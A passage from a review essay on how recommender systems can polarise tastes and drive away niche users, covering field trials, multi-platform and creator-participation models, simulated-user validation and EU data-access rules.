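Shashidhar and colleagues fitted their model to the platform's data and ran a simulation with it, in which the niche group again disengaged. They consider this concrete evidence that the model captures a real bias. The fit shows that the two groups' features overlap enough for the model to predict a decline. However, the simulation assumes that bad recommendations reduce visits, so it can't confirm that they do.

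Spotify listeners with narrow tastes were more likely to leave than those with broad tastes, even among equally active users. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, measured how similar each listener's songs were to one another for tens of millions of paying users in July 2018, then checked who was still active a year later. Among the least active users, the departure rate was 30 percentage points above the platform's average for those with the narrowest tastes and 5 points above it for those with the broadest. Among highly active users, it was 3 points above average for narrow tastes and 7 points below for broad ones.

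But a narrow taste need not be a niche one, since someone who plays only current hits also has a narrow taste. Poor service also seems unlikely to explain why listeners with narrow tastes leave more often. In a randomised experiment, Anderson and colleagues found that recommendations worked better for these listeners than for those with broad tastes. If bad recommendations were the main reason people left, one would expect listeners with broad tastes to leave more often. The researchers do not claim that narrow listening makes people leave, and they suggest that broad listening and staying may both be signs of enthusiasm for music.

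Other data suggest that people with niche tastes can be unusually active. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) compares users with above- and below-average preferences for popular items in datasets from Gowalla, Yelp and Amazon. In all three, the niche group contained more of the extremely active users. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2019) reports that niche users had the most recorded interactions on average, and users who preferred blockbusters had the fewest.

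These results are evidence against a simple link between niche taste and weak engagement, but they do not show that niche users are less likely to leave. People who gave up early leave short records or none, so the most active niche users may be the ones who stayed after many others left. Heavy use can also make a person's record look more niche, because someone who has already seen the popular films has to watch obscure ones.

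### Trials that change the service

Randomised trials provide stronger evidence. *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2022) describes one in Freadom, an app that helps Indian children learn to read English. Editors had been choosing the same stories for every child in a grade. For two weeks, some children instead got personalised recommendations in one section of the app, while a control group continued to get the editors' choices.

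The researchers gave each story a score of 1 if the child finished it, 0.5 if they only started it, and 0.3 if they only looked at its description. Over the two weeks, the total in the personalised section averaged 0.28 per child in the control group. Personalisation raised it by 0.334 (standard error 0.089) for niche readers, the children who mostly read less popular stories. For the other children, the estimated increase was 0.044 (standard error 0.063), so personalisation may have had no effect on them. The gap was wider among children who already used the app a lot, with an increase of 0.508 for niche readers and almost none for the rest.

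This is good evidence that a service aimed at typical tastes gives niche users less, and that they use it more when it suits them. The difference was just as clear among equally heavy readers, so heavy readers running out of popular stories does not fully explain it. However, the trial measured reading, not whether children left the platform. It also included only children who had already interacted with at least 60 stories, because the algorithm needs a long history to work well, so it excluded any with unusual tastes who gave up before reaching that number.

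Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, measured departures directly on the Japanese job platform Wantedly Visit. Recruiters there look through a ranked list of candidates and message some of them. The platform had ranked candidates by how likely a match was, which concentrated attention on those who already got plenty of messages. Candidates with few recent matches were much more likely to leave.

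In late 2025, the researchers randomly assigned about 6,000 recruiters to the usual ranking or a new one. The new ranking moved candidates up if they had received fewer than three recent messages and had a reasonable chance of a match. The researchers counted candidates as having left if they did not log in during the four weeks of the trial. The odds of leaving were about 4 per cent lower among candidates shown to recruiters with the new ranking (odds ratio 0.957, p = 0.128). The p-value implies a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.90 to 1.01, so the data are compatible with a reduction of up to a tenth or with no benefit.

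The estimate was more favourable for candidates who had received few or no messages than for those who had received at least three, as one would expect if the new ranking worked. But none of these differences was statistically significant either.

The trial was also a weak test of whether better service keeps people. It randomised recruiters rather than candidates, so many candidates appeared in both kinds of ranking, which would have diluted any effect. Ute and colleagues did not check whether the candidates they moved up received more messages or matches. If those candidates didn't, their service had hardly improved and they had little more reason to stay. Four weeks is also a short time to judge whether job seekers stay, since some may not log in again until their next job search. Others may leave because they have found work.

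## How rival platforms and creators change who leaves

A listener who gives up on one music service can usually try another, which then gains the data that the first one lost. The models so far omit this because they drop anyone who leaves a platform. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models a market with several services and several groups of users.

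Each group divides its time among the services and gradually shifts it towards those with a lower average loss for that group. One rule for this shift multiplies each service's share of the group's time by exp(−γ × loss), then rescales the shares to add up to one. γ sets how quickly people switch. Each service then retrains to lower its average loss over its current users, as in Hashimoto and colleagues' model. The groups' tastes and sizes stay fixed.

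Neither step can raise the total loss across all users, so the market tends towards a state where no small change would lower it. Suppose a group splits its time evenly between two services that suit it equally well, but not perfectly. If the group happens to spend slightly more time on the first service, that service adapts to the group and the second adapts to its other users. The group then has a reason to move the rest of its time to the first.

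Dean and colleagues prove that dynamically stable outcomes, to which the market returns after a small disturbance, assign each group to a single service. Each division of users' time has a lowest total loss that the services can reach. This lowest total is concave in the groups' time shares, so its minima lie at the corners, where every share is 0 or 1. The one exception is a group that splits its time among services that all suit it perfectly, and a tiny change in the losses can end that split. The proof assumes that there are no more services than groups and that people eventually give all their time to the best service, so it doesn't cover someone who always spends a fifth of their time on an old service out of habit.

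### Three groups and two services

Suppose 45 users have tastes at 0 on some scale, 45 have tastes at 1, and 10 have tastes at 3. As in the earlier example with two groups, each service offers one position on the scale, and a user's loss is the squared distance between that position and their taste.

| Arrangement | Positions offered | Loss per user at 0 | Loss per user at 1 | Loss per user at 3 | Total loss |
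|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One service for everyone | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 5.06 | 78.8 |
| Users at 0 and 1 share; users at 3 have their own | 0.5 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Users at 0 have their own; users at 1 and 3 share | 0 and 1.36 | 0 | 0.13 | 2.68 | 32.7 |

If both services offer 0.75 and everyone splits their time evenly, nothing changes. But if the services drift slightly apart, to 0.70 and 0.80, and γ = 1, the users at 0 spend 54 per cent of their time on the first service, while those at 1 and 3 spend 51 and 61 per cent of theirs on the second. Retraining then moves the services to 0.67 and 0.83, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.16. After many rounds, the market reaches the arrangement in the last row of the table. If the services had started at 0.5 and 2.5 instead, the users at 3 would have ended up with a service of their own.

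Both arrangements are stable because every group prefers the service it has. The only other way to divide the groups, with the users at 0 and 3 together, is unstable because their shared service would offer 0.55 and the users at 3 would be better off with the service at 1.

A second service lowers the total loss because each service has fewer tastes to reconcile. Hashimoto and colleagues showed that a single service can drive a group away by retraining, whereas Dean and colleagues found that retraining by several services tends to improve outcomes overall. However, the users at 1 were best off with a single service, since its compromise was close to their own taste. Similarly, when Dean and colleagues simulated 50 groups and repeatedly split one service into two, the total loss fell but some groups' losses rose.

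The market also can't be relied on to find the best arrangement, because retraining stops at the first stable arrangement it reaches. Finding the best one amounts to k-means clustering, the problem of sorting points around a fixed number of centres, which is computationally hard in general.

### Separate audiences

When services specialise, they can separate groups of people even if no service was designed to do so. Dean and colleagues used Californian census data to simulate three services that predicted commuting times for six racial groups. The groups ranged from 1.2 to 61 per cent of the population. Each started by dividing its time almost equally among the services and ended up using only one. The prediction task used real data, but the switching was simulated.

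Real markets are also divided by region. Most music streamers in China use Tencent, most in Mexico use Spotify, and most in the Middle East and North Africa use Anghami. Dean and colleagues suggest that retraining reinforces these divisions, because a service with few users from a region learns little about the region's music. They do not claim retraining is the main cause, and competition between firms and people's tendency to choose what others choose clearly matter too.

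This model does not establish that specialised services divide society. Users' tastes never change in it, so it cannot show polarisation, and it does not measure what people lose when they stop sharing a platform. Dean and colleagues say that whether the separation does more good than harm depends on the application.

### Groups too small to court

In the worse of the two stable arrangements, the ten users at 3 share a service with 45 people at 1, so they have little influence on what it offers. This arrangement breaks down only if the smaller group pulls the service so far from the users at 1 that they switch to the service at 0. That happens when the smaller group's taste lies beyond 6.5 if it has ten people, or beyond 11 if it has five. A smaller group can therefore be stuck with a worse service. Just short of those points, each member's loss is about 20 in the group of ten and about 81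 in the group of five.

Dean and colleagues suggest modelling people who give up on every service by adding a "null learner", an option that never changes. If this option has a loss of 2, the users at 3 abandon the shared service, which then moves to 1. Their loss there would now be 4, so they have even less reason to return. They would also have left if there had been only one service, so the rival doesn't keep them from leaving. Total loss, including the loss of those who left, falls from 32.7 to 20.

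A rival may also serve new users badly because it has learned only from its existing ones. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, call this the "overspecialization trap". In their model, each user chooses a favourite service with some fixed probability, regardless of quality, and otherwise picks the service with the lowest loss. If the probability of choosing the favourite is at least one half, a service can fit its own audience perfectly while being arbitrarily bad for the whole population, even when a single model could serve everyone well.

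One proposed remedy is for a service to learn from its rivals' predictions, for example by opening an account with a competitor. In a simulation, five services predicted whether people in Alabama had a job. One service that copied its rivals raised its accuracy across the whole population from about 60 to 78 per cent, roughly one point below a model trained on everyone. In a test with film ratings, copying reduced a service's squared error from about 6.2 to 3.5. The service in these tests knew which rival each person preferred, and so whose predictions to copy, but it still benefited when a moderate number of those preferences were wrong.

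### When viewers and creators leave together

A platform also depends on the people who make its content. If fans of Welsh-language comedy leave, its creators lose views and some of them stop posting, which gives the remaining fans a reason to leave too. *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (Kiyohara, Yao and Dean, 2025) models this loop. Creators in this model make more or less content, or join or leave the platform, whereas those in Lin and colleagues' model changed what they made.

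The policy sets how each viewer group's recommendations are divided among creator groups. Viewers' satisfaction with a creator group depends on how well its content matches their tastes and on the quality of that content. Quality rises with the number of creators in the group because the platform has more to choose from. In each round, the size of each viewer group moves part of the way towards a level that depends on its satisfaction, and the size of each creator group moves part of the way towards a level that depends on how many views it gets.

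This loop can have a tipping point. One of Kiyohara and colleagues' examples has one group of viewers and one group of creators, each with a size between 0 and 1. The platform can settle with viewers at 0.03 and creators at 0.06, or with viewers at 0.97 and creators at 0.94. Both groups can also stay at 0.5, but this balance is unstable. If both start at 0.49, they shrink towards the lower outcome under the same policy.

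Newcomers can add to a group's decline if they join each group in proportion to its current share of users, instead of arriving in fixed numbers as in Hashimoto and colleagues' model. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) simulates this with 1,000 users, split into groups of 495 and 505. Users who get no recommendation leave, and newcomers replace them. Members of the smaller group have a 40 per cent chance of a recommendation, compared with 50 per cent for the larger group, and the smaller group keeps shrinking.

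### Why the best policy for today can be worse later

The usual policy, which Kiyohara and colleagues call "myopic-greedy", recommends whatever satisfies the current viewers most. One of their examples, with one group of viewers and two groups of creators, shows how this can fail. The first creator group always gives viewers a satisfaction of 1. The second gives 0.9 plus 0.4 times its number of views, because views attract more creators and so improve quality. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the number of viewers settles at a level equal to their satisfaction.

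If the platform sends everyone to the first group, it gets 1 unit of viewers with a satisfaction of 1. The second group gets no views, so it still looks worse, at 0.9, and the greedy policy never switches to it. If the platform sends everyone to the second group, the number of viewers and their satisfaction both settle at 1.5, because 0.9 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.5. Total satisfaction, the number of viewers times their satisfaction, is then 2.25 instead of 1.

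A cautious trial would give a misleading result, even if it ran long enough for both populations to adjust. Sending a fifth of the recommendations to the second group lowers total satisfaction to 0.99, because the group grows too little to make up for its weaker match. The total rises above 1 only when the second group gets more than a quarter of the recommendations.

The greedy policy does well if extra creators improve quality at the same constant rate in every group. In that case, Kiyohara and colleagues prove that mixing in random recommendations only reduces total satisfaction for a single viewer group. For several groups, they prove upper and lower limits on total satisfaction that both fall as randomness increases.

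They also propose a "look-ahead" policy, which estimates the sizes the groups are heading towards and chooses recommendations that would give high satisfaction at those sizes. They compare it with the greedy policy and with random recommendations in two simulations, each with 20 groups of viewers and 20 of creators.

In the first simulation, which used artificial tastes and ran for 200 rounds, the greedy policy concentrated views on a few groups, and creators left. Random recommendations produced more total satisfaction than the greedy policy, and the look-ahead policy did best. The second simulation used tastes from KuaiRec, a dataset covering 1,411 viewers and 3,326 videos. In that simulation, the greedy policy beat random recommendations and roughly matched the look-ahead policy. A mixture weighted 60 per cent towards the look-ahead policy and 40 per cent towards the greedy policy did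 best.

The results differ because extra creators stop being useful at different points. In the artificial data, a group's quality stopped improving at around 100 creators, so spreading views over many groups worked better. Both simulations relied on assumptions about how viewers and creators come and go, so they don't show how much a real platform would lose by using a greedy policy. And since the look-ahead policy maximises total satisfaction, it could still lead to the loss of a small group whose viewers add little to the total.

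How a platform makes money may also give it the wrong incentive to support creators. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) shows in an economic model that a recommendation can benefit viewers overall even if the person who receives it would have preferred something else, because the attention encourages creators to produce better content. But a platform funded by advertising can't turn all of that benefit into revenue, so creators' exposure is worth a different amount to the platform than to viewers.

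### Users who change what the system learns

Users sometimes try to correct a recommender themselves. On TikTok, readers have organised to interact more with books by marginalised authors so that the platform will show those books to others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds.

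Fedorova and colleagues model a recommender that summarises a table of everyone's ratings by keeping only its strongest patterns. Suppose everyone rates honestly, with 100 people each giving a popular book 1, nine others each giving a niche book 1, and all other ratings 0. Here, the strength of each pattern, its singular value, is the square root of the number of people behind it, so the strengths are 10 and 3. If the system keeps only patterns stronger than 4, it estimates that the nine readers have no interest in anything and recommends them the popular book, which they don't like.

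Now suppose 50 of the majority rate the niche book 0.8, although they have no interest in it. The strengths become about 11 and 4.6, so the system keeps both patterns and the nine readers get their book. The majority still gets the popular book, which it rates more highly. But if all 100 join in, the weaker pattern falls to 2.3 and the system drops it. The ratings then look like those of one large audience that likes both books, so the system can no longer distinguish the nine.

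Fedorova and colleagues prove that a collective can help a minority with a single niche interest without worsening anyone's recommendations, though other minorities gain nothing. Members must rate the niche content highly enough to lift the niche pattern above the cut-off, but lower than their own favourites. Success is harder to guarantee if the members all like the same popular item. The proof covers only how much people like their final recommendations and leaves out the time members spend on content they don't want.

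The researchers also tested the idea on data from the book site Goodreads. They trained a language model on the histories of 85,238 readers to choose two of four young-adult books for each reader. They then retrained it on altered data, in which 80 per cent of the readers of popular books each added one of ten niche books to their shelves and interacted with an older book by one of the ten authors.

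When a test reader had shelved one of the niche books and the alternatives were by popular authors, the model recommended the niche book in 47 of 149 cases before the change and 145 after it. The model's overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2 per cent. However, there were only 10 to 26 test readers for each author, and few real campaigns could recruit 80 per cent of the mainstream audience. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller groups to work too, but did not test any. They also point out that bots could manipulate other people's feeds in the same way.

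## What a model must contain to reveal the harms

Most of the models so far can show only one of the two harms. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, users' tastes change but nobody leaves. Hashimoto and colleagues model users leaving, but keep their tastes fixed. De Pasquale and colleagues simulate both processes, but in separate models. To reveal both harms, a model needs users whose tastes can change, groups that can grow or shrink, and content that can disappear. It must also record what the system showed users, because otherwise nobody can check the model against real behaviour.

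### Tastes behind the clicks

De Pasquale and colleagues describe each user with two equations. The first, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, rₜ), gives the user's next internal state x from the current state and the recommendation r. The second, yₜ = g(xₜ, rₜ), gives the click or other response y that the platform records.

A model with only the second equation can miss a complete change of taste. If a recommender follows a user so closely that its top item always has an affinity of 0.9, the click rate stays level all year, even as the user moves from light comedy to conspiracy videos. Polarisation and mode collapse are changes in x, and they may leave y unchanged.

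Clicks can also change while tastes stay the same, for example when an item moves up the page. De Pasquale and colleagues assume in their simulation of polarisation that people engage more with content that is closer to their opinions, but acknowledge that people also engage with posts that offend them. A model that ignores this will count a rise in angry replies as a growing taste for the posts.

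In that simulation, each user has an opinion between 0 and 1. The system shows content at 1 to everyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. Each opinion then moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the content shown. A group that starts just above 0.5 and a group that starts just below it end up at opposite extremes.

Replacing a fifth of the recommendations with random content moves opinions only slightly away from the extremes. The average item shown to someone in the upper camp is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The camps therefore settle around 0.9 and 0.1, unless a run of random items moves people across the middle.

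### Who leaves and who arrives

A model can show exclusion only if its group sizes can change. Even then, survivor bias can hide the exclusion, because an average over current users covers only those who stayed. If 800 users have a satisfaction of 0.9 and 200 have 0.5, the average rises from 0.82 to about 0.86 when 100 of the less satisfied users leave.

One remedy is to keep each group's original weight, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 again. But survivor bias can also occur within a group. If the 100 who left had a satisfaction of 0.3 and the 100 who stayed have 0.7, the group's average rises from 0.5 to 0.7. A safer method is to follow everyone who was present at the start and count those who left at their last known satisfaction, which gives 0.82 in both cases.

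Modelling who joins is as important as modelling who leaves. In De Pasquale and colleagues' simulation, the group of 495 users keeps 40 per cent of its members each round, and the group of 505 keeps 50 per cent. Newcomers resemble the people already there, a tendency called homophily.

Let s be the smaller group's share of users. In an average round, 0.4s of the users are members who stay. The share of all users who leave is 0.6s + 0.5(1 − s), or 0.5 + 0.1s, and a fraction s of their replacements join the smaller group. Its new share is therefore

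0.4s + s(0.5 + 0.1s) = s(0.9 + 0.1s)

The group's share falls from 49.5 per cent to about 26 per cent after ten rounds and 11 per cent after twenty. It would decline in much the same way if it started at exactly half.

If newcomers instead came equally from both groups, the smaller group would level off at about 45 per cent. The retention rates are the same in both cases, so a platform that monitored only retention could not distinguish a mild imbalance from a group's near disappearance.

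### Memory and speed

In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, switching the algorithm off did not reverse its effect on opinions. A model without memory can't reproduce this result, because its users respond only to the current policy, so a platform could undo any damage by restoring an earlier one.

The model must also let users, creators and the system change at different speeds. Suppose a new policy gradually shifts people's tastes, which move 2 per cent of the remaining distance each week. A two-week test would measure about 4 per cent of the full effect, and a year-long test about 65 per cent. A system that retrains daily would adapt hundreds of times in that year. A model in which everything settles immediately leaves out this transition, including the period in Shashidhar and colleagues' simulation when both groups become more active before one crosses the threshold and declines.

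### The supply of content

A model with a fixed catalogue cannot show exclusion that begins when creators leave. If a small group's favourite creators stop posting, the model still offers their work, so the group appears content to stay.

To predict which creators will stop, the model has to track the attention they receive as well as the quality of their work. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that creators can receive very unequal attention even when the scores are perfectly accurate. Suppose two comedy channels score 0.51 and 0.50 with every viewer. If all viewers notice the first item in the list and only half notice the second, a 0.01 difference in score leaves the lower-scoring channel with half as much attention as the other. If that channel then closes, viewers have fewer items to converge on, which also makes mode collapse more likely.

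### A record of what the system showed

A missing click is ambiguous because the user may have disliked the item or never seen it. A usable log therefore has to include every item shown, its position, and the probability that the system would show it.

We can use these probabilities to correct for the system's choice of who gets a recommendation. Suppose it recommends a film to 90 of 100 comedy fans and 10 of 100 drama fans, chosen at random within each group. If 45 of those comedy fans and 2 of those drama fans watch it, 47 per cent of the people who got the recommendation watched the film. To estimate how many would have watched if everyone had got the recommendation, we divide each group's number of viewers by its probability of getting it. This gives 45/0.9 + 2/0.1 = 70 viewers out of 200, or 35 per cent.

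The correction fails if the system never shows the film to drama fans, because there is no data to reweight. Showing some items at random prevents this. Otherwise, a system with wrong estimates of a niche group's preferences may never show the group the items its members would prefer, so the log contains no evidence that the system could have served them better.

A platform learns less from random recommendations as a group shrinks. With 1,000 random recommendations to the group's members, it can estimate a 20 per cent response rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, provided the responses are independent. With 250, the margin is about 5 points. Random recommendations also influence the people who see them, and Jiang et al. and Lin et al. each found conditions in which such recommendations make the harm worse.

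### Recovering a taste that each observation changes

Recommending an item to measure a user's taste can change that taste. Dean and Morgenstern prove that a platform can still, in principle, recover the user's initial preferences if the items it shows "span" the space of tastes, meaning that no direction of taste is at right angles to all of them.

For example, a user's initial liking for comedy, politics and sport is (0.60, 0.48, 0.64), and the step size is 0.1. The system shows one item of each pure type, in that order. The comedy gets a rating of 0.60, and watching it pulls the user towards comedy. Rescaling then lowers the politics entry, so the political programme gets 0.463 instead of 0.48. The sports programme, shown last, gets 0.604 instead of 0.64.

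A system that assumed fixed tastes would underestimate the last two numbers, but one that knows the update rule can reverse the changes. It can calculate from the comedy rating that the first rescaling divided the vector by √(1 + 0.21 × 0.60²), or about 1.037, and 0.463 × 1.037 gives back 0.48. The two rescalings together divided the vector by about 1.060, and 0.604 × 1.060 gives back 0.64. The same principle applies when the items overlap, but the system has to solve the equations together.

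The proof shows that a small change in the starting vector leaves every rating unchanged only if the change is at right angles to every item shown, which is impossible when the items span the space. If the system shows only comedy, the ratings show that the user's comedy entry is 0.60, but not whether the rest of the user's taste is for politics or sport. A personalised recommender that keeps to a narrow range of items therefore makes its own effect hard to measure.

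The guarantee is local, so a distant starting vector might fit the same ratings even though no nearby one does. It also assumes exact ratings and a known step size. With exact ratings, showing one item twice in a row would reveal the step size, because each showing divides 1/a² − 1 by (1 + η)², where a is the rating and η is the step size. In the example, a second comedy shown straight after the first would get a rating of 0.636, which implies a step size of 0.1.

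With real data, noise could easily hide a difference of 0.036, and a better position on the screen could produce the same rise. Dean and Morgenstern leave estimating from noisy data and separating behaviour from true preferences to future work. Their result shows that the information can survive observation, but it does not yet give platforms a practical way to measure drift.

### Telling changed tastes from changed membership

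A population's average taste can change because people's tastes change or because people join or leave. Suppose that, of 100 users, half have a liking of 0.2 for some topic and half have a liking of 0.8, for an average of 0.5. If 25 of the less interested users leave, the average rises to 0.6. It also rises to 0.6 if everyone stays and each person's liking increases by 0.1. Following individual users distinguishes the two cases, because the remaining users' tastes are unchanged in the first case and stronger in the second.

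Tracking how the remaining users' preferences change does not separate preference shifts from departures when people leave because their tastes have changed. Suppose 100 users start with a preference score of 0.5, then half rise to 0.6 and the other half fall to 0.4 and quit. Everyone who remains has moved up by 0.1, although the average change among the original users is zero. To detect the downward shift, researchers have to reach the people who left, for instance with a survey outside the platform.

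Even a complete record of how each person changed does not show that the recommender caused the changes. De Pasquale and colleagues stress that friends influence each other's opinions, so a group may drift together regardless of what its members see in their feeds. Randomly assigning people to different recommendation policies, and counting those who leave when comparing the results, comes closest to isolating the recommender's effect.

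### Comparing policies and following them over time

Some earlier studies reported a "diversity paradox", in which recommenders made each person's consumption more varied but the population's consumption less varied. Barlacchi and colleagues argue that this paradox arises largely from comparing simulations only at their end.

In the end states, stronger reliance on recommendations went with more varied individual listening under all eight algorithms. The pattern was milder in the shopping data, with some exceptions at intermediate levels of reliance. This seems to contradict the steady narrowing over time, which occurred at every level of reliance.

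Both findings can be true. Suppose the Gini coefficient rises from 0.40 to 0.50 when people ignore recommendations and from 0.30 to 0.40 when they always follow them. People who follow recommendations would end up with more varied consumption than those who ignore them, but less varied than when they started.

Variety also declines when users ignore the recommender, so Barlacchi and colleagues go too far in calling the apparent gain in diversity illusory. Part of the decline may come from how variety is measured. Someone who has bought five things once each has a Gini coefficient of 0, and the first repeat purchase raises it.

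Their closer look at the gain is more persuasive. With one algorithm, SpectralCF, the most popular music gained almost no new listeners. People had spread their listening more evenly over music they already knew instead of exploring.

On the shopping data, the same algorithm raised the Gini coefficient for the population's purchases from 0.71 with no reliance to 0.95 with full reliance. In one example, increasing reliance from 20 to 80 per cent raised coffee purchases by 36 per cent and cut electrical outlet purchases by 86 per cent. A seller who lost that much trade might well withdraw, but the catalogue in the simulation is fixed.

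### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders use a large language model to write user profiles, generate extra training data or choose the items. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) presents a diagnostic for the errors this can introduce and how they spread through retraining. When a language model inferred film viewers' occupations from their histories, about 93 per cent of its answers were wrong. It labelled many viewers as film critics, an occupation not in the dataset.

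Park and colleagues then ran five rounds of recommending and retraining, each time adding the recommended items to users' histories as if the users had consumed them all. With a language-model recommender called A-LLMRec, the distance between the centres of two groups of users grew from 3.73 to 9.29. With LightGCN, a conventional recommender, the groups separated much less or not at all.

This distance is between the vectors that represent users inside the system, and the simulated users had no changing tastes of their own, so it does not show that people's preferences would polarise. The two groups' histories contained nearly the same mix of film genres. Raw distance would also grow if retraining stretched all the vectors. The researchers defined the groups by where users ended up, which makes growing separation easier to find, although they did the same for LightGCN.

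For 86 to 92 per cent of users, A-LLMRec gave the most weight to a past item that the system itself had added. This share fell to between 45 and 65 per cent when half of the added items were ones people had really consumed. Recall, the share of users' actual choices that the system recommended, then rose by 24 per cent over the five rounds, whereas it fell by up to 6 per cent when all the added items were the system's own recommendations. A platform therefore needs to record which interactions came from its recommendations and which came from people's independent choices.

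### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Researchers have long lacked an agreed way to decide what a model must contain to reveal these harms. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) criticised studies of recommenders for using widely differing methods and describing them too unclearly for others to interpret or repeat. The survey *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems* (2022) found no generally accepted way to check a simulator's quality.

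*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) proposes treating failure in simulation as strong evidence against a recommender, but not treating success as a guarantee that it will work in practice. This is sensible for accuracy but less so for social harms, since a simulated population may polarise only because the researchers assumed that disliked content repels people.

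Language models can play users who read descriptions and give reasons for their choices, which makes the simulated users look more realistic. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed social simulations of this kind and found that many studies checked only whether the behaviour seemed believable. Even the most rigorous checks did not adequately show that a model was accurate enough for its purpose.

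In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real ones in 55 past experiments on a food recommendation platform. They created one simulated user for each real user, using only information from before the experiment, and predicted the average number of pages people would visit. Their simulator's results correlated more closely with the real ones than earlier simulators' results did. They also used it to choose settings for a live system, where the average viewing ratio then rose from 0.52 to 0.59.

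This is good evidence that simulated users can help predict short-term engagement. Bougie and colleagues did not test whether simulated users' tastes drift as real people's do, or whether simulated users abandon a platform for the same reasons. They also asked another language model to judge how human the simulated users seemed, which is close to the kind of check Larooij and Törnberg criticise.

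An average can be right even when individual predictions are wrong. In *AlignUSER* (2026), several existing language models and simulators correctly predicted real users' exact next action only 8 to 23 per cent of the time.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, found an error in simulated users that is directly relevant to exclusion. They gave each simulated user a list of 20 items spread over five pages, then made the lists worse until only two of the 20 items suited the user. Users they had labelled "highly active" kept browsing anyway, and in one simulator, SimUSER, these users almost always reached the last page.

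The label also raised their reported satisfaction. In the Agent4Rec simulator with film data, simulated users labelled as less active gave an average score of 3.2 when half of the items suited them. When the researchers relabelled them as highly active and gave them the worst lists, the average was 6.5. In the real data, however, more active people tended to give lower ratings. A simulation with this flaw could show a badly served group as satisfied and staying on the platform.

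Kim and colleagues make simulated users' exits more plausible by giving each user a personal standard of quality, based on their history, and having them leave after two consecutive pages below it. But the researchers wrote this rule themselves, so it isn't evidence of when real people leave. The rule also models ending a session, which is different from giving up a service.

*Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, a 2026 paper on simulated experiments, focuses on whether a simulator picks the version that performs better with real users, and notes that no standard framework exists for such evaluations. Picking the better version is useful for product decisions, but a simulator could do this every time and still fail to predict that a small group of users would leave.

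Pattern-oriented modelling is a harder test. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes it as requiring a model to reproduce several observed patterns at once. This helps rule out models that get one total right for the wrong reason. To validate a simulator for these harms, researchers could fit it to data from before a policy change, then check how well it predicts each group's retention, individual changes in taste and the number of active creators after the change.

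### What to monitor

Until simulators pass such tests, platforms have to look for the harms in their own data. The table lists some early signs.

| Warning sign | What it may mean | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rises among current users but not among everyone present at the start | Survivor bias | Records of people who left |
| A group keeps its size, but more of its members are newcomers | Exclusion that arrivals conceal | Joining and leaving dates for each group |
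| The worse-retained group also supplies a falling share of newcomers | A decline that reinforces itself | Group membership of newcomers |
| The same people's tastes gather in fewer clusters, with less variety inside each | Polarisation or mode collapse | Individual histories and repeated surveys |
| A group likes randomly shown items more than the system predicted | The system has misjudged the group | A log of random exposures |
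| Creators with small audiences post less | A later loss of their audience | Creators' output and the attention they receive |
| More of the training data comes from the system's own recommendations | The system is increasingly learning from itself | The source of each interaction |

None of these signs proves harm. A group may shrink because a rival has launched a better service, and tastes may converge because of a popular new series. The signs give a platform reason to compare its current policy with a different one by randomly assigning users to each.

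### Who can obtain the data

Platforms hold most of this information, and outsiders can see little of it. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act places special duties on very large platforms and search engines, meaning those that at least a tenth of the EU population uses each month. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to its list of these services in August 2026.

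These companies must assess the systemic risks of their services and publish the results along with independent audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the reports as long, legalistic and hard to understand, and presents a searchable public library of them. The reports contain the companies' own assessments, so they cannot replace individual records that researchers can analyse themselves.

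Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to request platform data to study systemic risks. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which contains notes on a September 2026 lecture by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, describes this access as helpful but imperfect. The risks include harm to political processes, minorities and fundamental rights, so a study of political polarisation fits easily, but a study of why fans of obscure music leave a streaming service may not.

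The type of data matters too. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) points out that neither the Act nor its detailed access rules define "data", and argues that platforms interpret it narrowly as predefined, aggregated and anonymised datasets. Aggregates such as monthly averages would be of little use here because they cannot distinguish people whose tastes changed from people who left, or show what the system offered to either group.

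Privacy rules limit what the platforms themselves can measure. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), a platform should stop collecting and processing personal data to profile users for as long as they choose a feed that does not rely on profiling. This protects those users but makes it harder to use them as a comparison group when measuring changes in taste. Voluntary surveys could supply some of the missing data.

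Researchers have also lost older sources of data. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter withdrew free access to its research interface in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following year. Browser extensions like the one Stray and colleagues used work without a platform's help, but they collect no data from the phone app or from people who have uninstalled them.

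## Policies that stay optimal in the environment they create

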